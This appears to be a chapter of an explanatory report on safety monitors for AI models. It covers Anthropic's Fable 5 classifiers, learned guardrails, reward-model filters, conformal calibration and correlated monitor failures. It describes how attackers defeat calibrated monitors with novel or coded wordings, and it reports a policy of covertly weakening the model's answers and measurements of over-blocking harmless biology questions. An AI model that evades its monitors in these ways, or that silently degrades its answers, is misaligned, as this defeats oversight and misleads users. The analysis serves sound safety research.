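Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused about one exchange in 2,000 on real traffic. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it instead set the model's classifiers to stop almost every biology question. Eight weeks later it introduced a retrained classifier that, according to the published figures, triggers much less often. The figures don't show whether it still catches dangerous requests.

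### Almost all biology blocked

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, but Fable 5 has four added classifiers: one for cybersecurity, one for biology and chemistry, one for attempts to copy the model's abilities, and one for frontier AI development. When a request triggered one of the first three, Anthropic's apps sent it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback. Developers who connected their own software received a refusal unless they had set up a fallback themselves.

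Anthropic's earlier classifiers covered only a narrow range of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic gave two reasons for broadening this coverage: well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research, and models had become better at real scientific work. For example, Mythos-class models beat specialized protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This ability is useful for gene therapy, but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

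Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes another test, in which six biologists, each paired with a language-model expert, planned how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams with a plant-disease specialist. The teams had 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Six teams are a small sample, but the result helps explain why Anthropic was worried. Anthropic concluded that the model still fell short of its threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

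Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly, so it put robustness and coverage first and left precision for later. It reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes programmers and everyone else who never asks about biology, so a biology student would have triggered the classifiers much more often.

An unnamed tester measured how much worse in *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, using the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU:

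| Subject | Questions blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the blocks came from Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had decided to block most biology, so blocking the giraffe question was correct under that rule, even though the blocked questions were harmless and the tester calls the blocks misfires. Under the same rule, the classifier should also have blocked the four virology questions it allowed.

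The results also suggest that the classifier was bad at ranking questions by risk. If it gave each question a single score, the four virology questions it passed scored lower than all 15 school questions, so it ranked virology above school biology in at most 165 of the 225 possible pairs, or 73%. This evidence is weak because exam questions on virology are harmless too, and because if the four passes had fallen at random among the 30 questions, all four would have been in virology about 5% of the time.

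Users complained, and some reported that sessions stopped in the middle of a task. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, independent testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered, because Anthropic's coding tool recorded a fallback only in a separate log entry.

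Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, defended the broad setting, arguing that the realistic alternative was having only Opus, so falling back to it 5% of the time was worth accepting. This seems right for people who rarely ask about biology, and even a student using the app got an answer from Opus, which would otherwise have been the best model available. The argument is less convincing when a block produces an error instead of a fallback, as happened to the unnamed tester, who ran the questions through a command-line program. One such error can halt a larger automated job.

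### Hidden safeguards for AI development

Anthropic took a different approach to requests about frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. At launch, Fable 5 answered these requests itself, but Anthropic deliberately weakened the answers without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, which lists changes to the prompt and "steering vectors" (numbers added to a model's internal activations to change its behavior) among the methods. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards, and estimated that the weakening would affect 0.03% of traffic.

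The policy drew hostile reactions, including from people who often agree with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would advance the frontier and concentrate power by still using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, complained that the limits would get in the way of scientists who build AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research.

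Anthropic backed down the next day, apologized, and made these requests fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like the others. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. It said an invisible one could be narrower, which allowed it to ship quickly "with very few false positives".

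This argument has some merit, because an attacker who sees a block learns which wording failed. But hiding the block also hides the monitor's mistakes. A user who wrongly gets a weakened answer will probably think the model is bad at the task, and so won't report a false positive. With the biology classifier, users could at least see that it was blocking too much.

### The August retraining

In June, US export controls took Fable 5 off the market. It returned on July 1 with a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the jailbreak behind the controls in over 99% of cases, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The repair of the biology classifier took longer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes these steps:

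1. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution and described harmless uses in detail.
2. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes.
3. Anthropic developed new training data from the revised constitution.
4. It retrained the classifier on that data.
5. It checked that the new version would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content but allow more harmless requests. (Dual-use knowledge can serve both good and harmful purposes.)

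In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework should now reach Fable 5 much more often. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Opus 5, so Anthropic doesn't recommend Fable 5 for professional biology or drug development.

Anthropic also deliberately keeps blocking some harmless requests. It places requests on a spectrum from clearly harmless through dual-use to clearly harmful, and sets the classifier's boundary on the harmless side of the dual-use requests. The requests between the boundary and the dual-use ones are a safety margin, which the classifier blocks even though they are very likely harmless. This margin was very wide at launch, and the update narrowed it.

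A margin like this makes sense when a miss costs much more than a false alarm. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of letting a harmful one through and F the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking has the lower expected cost if

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier should block every request with more than about a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Nearly all the requests it blocks near that threshold will be harmless, even if its probabilities are exactly right. Falling back to a good model instead of refusing makes F smaller, which justifies an even wider margin. A classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones can use a narrower margin at the same level of caution, because it gives fewer harmless requests a doubtful score.

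Some complaints continued. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes one user who joked that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

### Two ways to cut fallbacks by 85%

Anthropic says the classifier has become better at distinguishing harmless from dual-use requests. The 85% figure can't establish this, because raising the threshold of the old classifier could have produced the same drop.

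Suppose that 10,000 biology requests include 100 the classifier should stop, and that it scores each request from 0 to 1:

| Score from the old classifier | Should pass | Should be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1,999 | 1 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 6,771 | 29 |
| Above 0.8 | 1,130 | 70 |

With the threshold at 0.2, the classifier blocks 8,000 requests and misses one that it should stop. Raising the threshold to 0.8 cuts the blocks to 1,200, a fall of exactly 85%, without any retraining. But now the classifier misses 30 of the 100. A retrained classifier could also block 1,200 requests, made up of 1,101 that should pass and 99 that shouldn't, and still miss only one:

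| Version | Wrongly blocked | Rightly blocked | Total blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier, threshold 0.2 | 7,901 | 99 | 8,000 | 1 |
| Old classifier, threshold 0.8 | 1,130 | 70 | 1,200 | 30 |
| Retrained classifier | 1,101 | 99 | 1,200 | 1 |

Users would hardly notice the difference between the last two versions, since both block about 11% of the requests that should pass. In practice, the difference would be even harder to see in the fallback count, because harmful requests are much rarer than in this example. If one biology request in 100,000 were harmful, the classifier could miss every harmful request and the count would barely change.

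We would need the miss rate on the same test requests before and after the change to distinguish these cases. Anthropic's announcement gives neither rate, nor does it describe the test set or state its size. "Generally trigger" could mean 99% or 80%. Anthropic may have good reasons not to publish the test requests, but it did publish a block rate for the cybersecurity jailbreak. At launch, it also reported that an external bug bounty for its cybersecurity classifiers had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. It gave no such figure for biology in either announcement.

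The constitution also changed, so the two versions define mistakes differently. If Anthropic's rules no longer cover school biology, letting a giraffe question through is correct under the new rules but would have been an error under the old ones. Some of the 85% therefore probably comes from people changing their minds about what to block. If the new classifier still stops everything that the old one rightly stopped, at most 15% of the launch version's biology fallbacks were correct under the new rules.

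There is still some reason to think the improvement is real, since Anthropic wrote new rules and trained on new data, which is more work than moving a threshold requires. Rerunning the 120 exam questions could provide more evidence. If the old classifier used a single score, raising its threshold could not make it block more than the original 11 virology questions. A new version that passed all the school questions and blocked 13 or 14 of the virology questions would therefore have to rank the questions differently. This test of discrimination would be easy to run, although it wouldn't measure the miss rate on dangerous requests.

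Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists biology among the categories with the company's lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. Anthropic cites this low rate to justify charging for some blocked biology requests, which is meant to discourage coordinated attacks. But it counts a false positive only when the classifier fires on content that the classifier's rules allow. By that definition, a vaccine researcher's virology question that falls back to another model is correctly blocked, so the rate could be close to zero even if the classifier were useless to that researcher.

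### What took weeks

The revised classifier reached Anthropic's own products on August 6, 58 days after the launch, with other companies' cloud platforms to follow. Anthropic says rewriting the constitution took "several weeks" but doesn't say how long the other steps took. For the rewrite, people had to decide which uses were harmless and how much risk to accept, and experts had to read the result. The constitutional method largely automates the next two steps, creating new training data and retraining the classifier. The final check may have needed both people and software.

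The automation probably saved a lot of labor, but it couldn't identify the exceptions Anthropic needed to write. Some of that information came from users. Anthropic asks them to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to narrow the safeguards. People who get past a classifier have no reason to report it, so these reports are much better for correcting over-blocking than for catching requests the classifier should have blocked.

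The search for misses is becoming more automated. In October, Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with the bug bounties it had run on its biological-weapons classifiers between April and September. The system matched or beat the best human attack in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of classifiers. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks to months. The dates suggest that these generations include classifiers used on Fable 5, but the comparison measured how well the system attacks and doesn't show whether the August version misses more than its predecessor.

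Anthropic kept the same biological safeguards when it released the more capable Fable 5.1 on September 1. One advantage of an external monitor is that developers can move it to a new model without starting over. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, vetted life scientists can now use Mythos 5.1 with looser biology safeguards through a verification program. Better classifier training could not have fully replaced this program, which provides information about who is asking. A vaccine developer and an attacker may send the same question, and Ferrando's theorem implies that a classifier that receives only the text must treat both alike.

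A separate disclosure in August concerned older biology classifiers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that these classifiers had been switched off for eleven months on contractors' exchanges with Anthropic's models. A fallback count or a miss rate measured on test requests would not have revealed this gap, because the classifiers never received the exchanges.

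## Monitors learned from outcomes and from reward models

Anthropic's experts had to write down which biology questions the classifier should stop. But some harms, such as a car crash or an over-budget shopping cart, are easier to recognize than the actions that lead to them. Developers can train a monitor on such results if they have a simulator or enough recorded runs. If they want the monitor to judge the quality of answers, they can train it on people's judgments of which answers are better. People still decide which results are bad, but they don't write rules for individual actions.

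### A value for the worst moment ahead

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) train a guardrail by reinforcement learning in simulation. They start from a margin ℓ, a number that is negative when something has gone wrong. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the cart's total.

The value V of a situation is the smallest margin that will occur from then on if the agent does everything it can to avoid failure. If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. For an action a that leads from situation z to situation z′,

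Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(z′), V(z′)}, and V(z) is the largest Q(z, a) over all actions a.

If the outcome is uncertain, the formula uses the average of V(z′). It keeps only the worst moment, so good driving later can't make up for a crash, whereas the calculation behind the aircraft table adds up penalties over time.

In one of the shopping tests, the budget was $50 and the cart held seven items worth $469.89. The agent could delete five items before checkout. An unguarded agent, based on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model, made the deletions below. The last two columns follow from the prices, counting only the margin at checkout:

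| Item deleted | Cart total | Lowest total still reachable | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | $469.89 | $31.46 | 18.54 |
| $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 | 18.54 |
| $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 | 18.54 |
| $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 | −0.99 |
| $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 | −68.98 |
| $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 | −68.98 |

Every deletion lowered the total, but the third also made failure unavoidable. A monitor that evaluated each deletion only by its immediate effect would have had no basis for flagging the third.

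The guardrail has to learn such values from text, such as a description of the road or the contents of a web page. Pandya and colleagues fine-tune a small language model with 1 billion parameters and treat its scores for possible next tokens as estimates of Q. They train it with a slightly different formula,

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(z′) + γ × min{ℓ(z′), V(z′)},

where γ is below 1. Without this change, a wrong estimate can persist forever. If the margin is always 5 and the first estimate is 3, the original formula gives min{5, 3} = 3 at every update. With γ = 0.9 the estimate becomes 3.2, then 3.38, and eventually approaches 5.

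The guardrail allows an action if its Q is positive and otherwise replaces it with the action with the highest Q. A shield works in much the same way, but its algorithm needs an explicit model of the environment and produces a proof. The learned guardrail needs only a simulator, and its Q-values are estimates.

### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the driving test, text describes a car's position and the obstacles around it, and the guardrail chooses whether to steer left, right or straight ahead. Pandya and colleagues first let each guardrail's recovery policy steer the whole way:

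| Recovery policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on exact positions instead of text | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Their guardrail | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning, no training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The untrained models had never practiced in this simulator, and GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning. The third row is more informative. Success rose from 44.4% to 81.9% when labels from the exact-position policy replaced the language model's ratings, so the poor result came mostly from the ratings.

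They then used guardrails to supervise three Llama agents. They mainly compared the new guardrail with Llama Guard, a text classifier they retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. Llama Guard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever it raised an alarm. The agents reached the goal no more often than without it. Adding a recovery policy barely helped, since the alarm often came too late to avoid a crash. The new guardrail gave the highest success rate with all three agents, without being retrained for each one.

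However, it recognized only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery policy would fail. It overestimated how well that policy could bring the car back to safety.

The shopping result is less impressive because GPT-4o, without any training, matched the guardrail. Both kept seven of eight carts within budget, while the Llama models kept four or five. Always deleting the most expensive item gives the lowest possible total, so a few lines of ordinary code that applied this rule would do at least as well.

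In the driver-assistance test, the guardrail could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. Giving advice when the guardrail predicted danger raised the driver's success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%. For a driver instructed to heed only urgent advice, the rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. However, the prompt included the correct steering action, so this test mainly measures how persuasively the guardrail words its advice.

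Pandya and colleagues list the need for a simulator with reliable outcomes as a limitation of their guardrail. A car simulator can register a collision, but it is much harder to simulate everything that might follow from a leaked document or a badly worded email. The guardrail also learns one fixed definition of failure, so changing that definition requires retraining.

### ProbGuard's Markov chain

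*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) learns from recorded runs. An expert chooses true-or-false statements about the situation, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Each combination of true and false values is one state. A program then counts how often the recorded runs move from one state to another and turns the counts into probabilities. The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state.

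Suppose a household robot must not leave a lit stove unattended for more than ten minutes. A small chain has the states "in the kitchen", "away" and "away too long", and the recorded runs contain these moves:

| From | To "in the kitchen" | To "away" | To "away too long" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen | 79 | 19 | impossible |
| Away | 24 | 19 | 4 |

Wang and colleagues add 1 to the count of every possible move, so that moves missing from the recordings don't get zero probability. With these counts, a robot in the kitchen stays there with probability 80/100 = 0.8 and leaves with probability 0.2. When it is away, it returns with probability 25/50 = 0.5, stays away with probability 0.4 and breaks the rule with probability 0.1.

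Let K(n) and A(n) be the probabilities of staying safe for n more steps, starting in the kitchen or away. Both are 1 for n = 0, and after that

K(n) = 0.8 × K(n − 1) + 0.2 × A(n − 1),
A(n) = 0.5 × K(n − 1) + 0.4 × A(n − 1).

Over three steps, K is 0.956 and A is 0.834. The monitor intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ. With θ = 0.9, it intervenes as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen, before it has broken any rule. Over six steps, K is 0.884, so the monitor intervenes even when the robot is next to the stove. Over an unlimited time, both probabilities fall to zero, so a chain for long-term predictions also needs a safe final state, such as "stove off, task finished".

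Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on a simulated household robot that ran on GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the robot or added a warning to its prompt:

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

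Without the monitor, the unsafe and successful shares add up to 100%, so every run apparently ended in one of these two ways. If so, stopping runs at θ = 0.5 prevented about 19 unsafe runs and 18 successful ones per 100. About 51% of the stopped runs would have been unsafe, compared with 41% of all runs, so the monitor did only a little better than stopping runs at random. Warning the robot worked much better, probably because a false alarm then does little harm.

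They also tested it on seven dangerous scenarios in a driving simulator, along with safe drives to measure false alarms:

| θ | Warning before the violation | Safe drives flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 to 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 to 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 to 38.66 s | 100% |

The paper's abstract reports warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but at the threshold used for that result, the monitor flagged every safe drive. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms, but three of its seven warnings came less than a second ahead.

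### What 30 recorded runs can guarantee

ProbGuard guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its predicted probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, Wang and colleagues calculate that the driving models need 185 to 1,016 runs. A stronger guarantee for the household models needs between 530 and about 100,000 runs.

The lower figure of 185 matches Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for estimating a single probability, which requires ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) runs. Wang and colleagues learned each tested model from only 30 runs. The same inequality then gives a margin of about 0.25, so a prediction of 0.7 could mean a true probability anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95. They say they wanted to test how useful the monitor was with little data, not to certify it.

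More runs wouldn't fix a bad choice of states. If the danger depends on how much water is left in the pot, but the states don't include the water level, the chain gives the same prediction for a full pot and an almost empty one. The guarantee doesn't cover this kind of error.

### Reward models as filters

An answer to a question usually has no observable outcome like a crash, so developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to give each answer a score. The usual training method assumes that people prefer an answer with score r₁ to one with score r₂ with probability 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), and adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices.

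An operator can reject every output that scores below a threshold. Alternatively, the operator can have the guarded system write n outputs and keep the one with the highest score, which is called best-of-n.

Selecting more strongly sounds safer, but it also finds more of the scorer's mistakes. Suppose one output in 1,000 is harmful, and the reward model wrongly gives it a higher score than any harmless output. Best-of-n selects a harmful output whenever the n candidates contain one, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ:

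| Candidates | Chance of selecting a harmful output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

A strict threshold has the same problem if the system keeps generating outputs until one passes. If 1% of harmless outputs pass but all of these harmful ones do, about 9% of the outputs that pass are harmful.

The classic experiment on over-optimization is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges. The researchers trained other reward models on its labels, used them to select outputs, and scored those outputs with the gold model. As selection became stronger, the gold score first rose and later fell, while the trained model's own score was misleadingly high.

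Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of training data to this picture. They measure the strength of selection by K, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. In a simplified model, they prove that the average gain in true quality is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in true quality, M is the number of labelled comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the term with M, stronger selection can't raise this limit, because the comparisons contain too little information about which answers are better.

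Their experiments used between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, again labelled by a large reward model. The best achievable gain closely followed √(ln M), which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold increase in data. These results concern average quality, so they don't directly predict how often a filter will pass a rare harmful output.

### Accuracy on pairs of answers

The usual tests of reward models count how often the better answer gets the higher score. *ARES* (2026) describes a method that uses automated attacks to look for a reward model's weaknesses, then retrains the model on the results. On one set of dangerous requests, this raised accuracy from 78.7% to 94.8%, with almost no change on ordinary conversation and reasoning.

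*Reward Auditor* (2025) reports that nearly all the reward models it covers are fragile on safety questions when the test conditions vary. Some tests of reward models also contain errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) lists six questionable items in the safety part of RewardBench 2, a common test. In one, the answer marked correct refuses to write a *Game of Thrones* script and a harmless fan-fiction outline is marked wrong, so a reward model that rightly prefers the outline loses points.

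A reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still be a poor filter, because a filter has to compare scores across questions. Suppose that for one question a refusal scores 3 and a harmful answer scores 2, while for another a good answer scores 1 and a poor one scores 0. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold that rejects the harmful answer also rejects the good one.

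### A threshold that bounds the miss rate

Conformal calibration sets a threshold so that the miss rate stays below a chosen limit, even if the scorer is bad. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applies it to warning systems, where examples of real danger are scarce and hard to collect.

Suppose developers have 99 outputs that people have labelled harmful, and they want to miss at most 5% of harmful outputs. They score all 99 and set the filter to reject every output that scores no higher than the fifth-highest of these scores. A new harmful output from the same source is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 harmful outputs, counting itself. It gets through only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%.

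In general, with n examples and a limit α on the miss rate, developers use the k-th highest score, where k is α × (n + 1) rounded down. If k is zero, only a filter that blocks everything meets the limit, so the lowest miss rate this method can otherwise guarantee is 1/(n + 1). With Anthropic's 52 real overeager actions, the lowest possible limit would be 1.9%. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 examples.

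The 5% is also an average over possible sets of examples, so one particular set of 99 may well give a threshold with a true miss rate of 3% or 7%. And the limit applies to each output separately, so an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

Calibration doesn't make the scorer better at telling harmful outputs from harmless ones, so a low miss rate may require blocking many outputs. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) shows the same trade-off in the opposite direction, limiting false positives in a phishing and spam filter. With GPT-4o as the scorer, calibration cut the false-positive rate from 1.5% to 0.1%, but the share of bad emails caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. GPT-4o gave only ten different scores, so there were few thresholds to choose from.

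Which rate the developers limit also matters. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for agents that operate phones, limits the share of proposed actions that are both harmful and allowed. If only one proposed action in 1,000 is harmful, a 1% limit holds even without a monitor. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in tool calls, where important fields, such as the recipient of a payment, are rare and most fields are harmless. On one benchmark, a filter with an overall violation limit of 10% allowed only 2.9% but let through every attack on the important fields.

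They therefore set a separate threshold for each type of field. This needs enough examples of each type, but each calibration set had at most 22 examples of passwords and other credentials. The lowest limit they could guarantee for credentials averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model.

### When the new cases come from somewhere else

The proof assumes that the new harmful output is equally likely to have any rank among the examples. Attackers have a strong incentive to break this assumption. If all 99 examples are plain English requests and an attacker finds a code that the reward model scores highly, the monitor can miss 100% of coded requests even though the calculation was correct.

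Bista and colleagues describe how much a change in the cases can loosen the bound. If the distributions of old and new cases differ by ε in total variation distance (the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event), a limit of α becomes α + ε. For example, a shift of 0.05 turns a limit of 1% into 6%. The paper states this for false positives, but the same argument works for misses. An attacker who uses only wordings absent from the examples can push ε close to 1, which makes the bound uninformative.

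Best-of-n sampling can break the assumption even without an attacker. If developers calibrate the filter on ordinary outputs and then use its reward model to pick the best of 100, the filter receives only the outputs which that model scored highest. The harmful ones among them will tend to be those the model scored too high.

A limit on error can also fail when the prompt changes. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a system that answers only when its confidence is high enough, with its risk of error limited to 10%. A change to formal wording caused no problem, but when the prompt asked for explicit reasoning steps, the risk rose to 20.3%. Recalibrating on examples with the new prompt lowered it to 6.7%.

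In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a threshold that raised no false alarms on 192 harmless replies during calibration wrongly flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies on new kinds of tasks. For a second model, the figure was 69 of 192. The first model's threshold also cut the number of real problems caught from 11 of 19 to 1.

Recalibration restores the bound if developers can label enough examples of the new kind. This is realistic for a new prompt style, because the operator knows when the style changes and can collect examples beforehand. For a new attack, someone first has to notice the harmful outputs that got through, and the attacker can change the wording again before anyone has found 99 of those outputs.

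## Whether monitor and guarded system miss the same things

Calibration measures a monitor's miss rate on harmful outputs like those developers collected. In use, the monitor matters only when the guarded system has already failed, and its miss rate may be much higher in those cases.

Suppose that a chatbot fails on 5% of dangerous requests by answering them, and that a monitor would fail on 5% of the same requests by letting a harmful answer through. If the failures are independent, both happen on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the requests. In general, if the failure rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between the failures is ρ,

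P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂)).

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for two language models that accept the same false claim. With two failure rates of 5%, it gives:

| Correlation | Both fail | Share of the chatbot's failures that the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
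| 0.25 | 1.4% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

With a correlation of 0.5, the monitor misses more than half of the harmful answers that the chatbot actually gives, although a test on all dangerous requests would show a miss rate of only 5%. Anthropic's figures for auto mode are consistent with this, since the classifier missed a larger share of real overeager actions than of synthetic attempts to leak data. However, these were different kinds of action, which could also explain the gap.

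A high correlation between the two systems' failures doesn't prove that the systems have anything in common. Suppose 10% of requests are hard, and two unrelated systems each fail on a random half of the hard ones and on none of the others. Each then fails on 5% of all requests and both fail on 2.5%, so their failures have a correlation of 0.47.

### Four routes to a shared blind spot

Besides hard cases, there are four ways in which a monitor and a guarded system can come to miss the same things:

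1. They learned from the same data or descend from the same model. For example, Cunningham and colleagues guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a classifier that they fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.
2. They follow the same mistaken specification. If a refund policy overlooks split refunds, an agent that obeys the policy and a monitor that enforces it will both allow two refunds of $30.
3. They receive the same faulty input, or an abstraction that leaves out the same detail. A broken emergency sensor misleads both the traffic-light controller and its shield.
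4. One model produces both the monitor and the tests for it, as when VeriGuard's model writes the code and the constraints. This doesn't make the monitor miss more, but it hides what the monitor misses.

A monitor built on logic doesn't share the guarded system's training, but it can still miss the same hazards. The Cedar engine that enforces Mondl and colleagues' hospital rules wasn't trained on data, so it can't have picked up a language model's habits. But GPT-5.2 drafted the hospital policy, and the agents in the recorded runs used GPT-5, an earlier model in the same series. If GPT-5.2 left a hazard out of the policy, the rule against it is missing from both the agents' instructions and the text that the pipeline translated. Neither of the pipeline's critics is likely to find the gap, since one checks only the form of the rules and the other, a Gemini model like the generator, compares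 them with that same text.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Hand-building doesn't guarantee independence either. The classic evidence is a 1986 experiment on N-version programming, described in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the versions vote so that the majority overrides a version with a mistake. The method works as well as its supporters hoped only if the versions fail independently.

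Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. They used the output of a heavily tested reference program as the right answers.

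Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 inputs.

In the results, program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from California, failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected overlap would have been 0.3 inputs. Although program 20 was right 99.9% of the time, it would have been useless as a monitor for program 8.

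About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Knight and Leveson attribute such faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis rather than to the specification. Shape of Code reports no known published study that isolates the effect of sharing a specification. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that critics misstated what the researchers did. Knight and Leveson had themselves warned that the result might not extend to other programs.

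Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to 23 language models working through five coding agents. This produced 69 programs in three programming languages, 48 of which passed the 200 initial tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

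Twenty-one of the programs failed at least once, which gives 210 pairs. In 121 of these pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened in 65% of the pairs written with the same coding agent and 55% of those written with different ones, so switching agents reduced the overlap only a little. The most common fault was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points lie nearly in a line, that circle is enormous and a much smaller one would contain them. The paper's introduction attributes most errors to weaknesses in the specification, but its detailed analysis treats this one as a programming mistake. An ambiguity in the specification about how to measure angles did cause some of the other failures.

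Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. Voting can correct a mistake only if just one of the three programs makes it.

The students' programs failed together about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent, and the agents' programs about four times as often. The lower ratio doesn't show that the agents' programs were more diverse, because an input counts the same whether two programs fail on it or fifteen do. These results give no reason to assume that people working separately produce independent monitors.

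### Language models that repeat each other's mistakes

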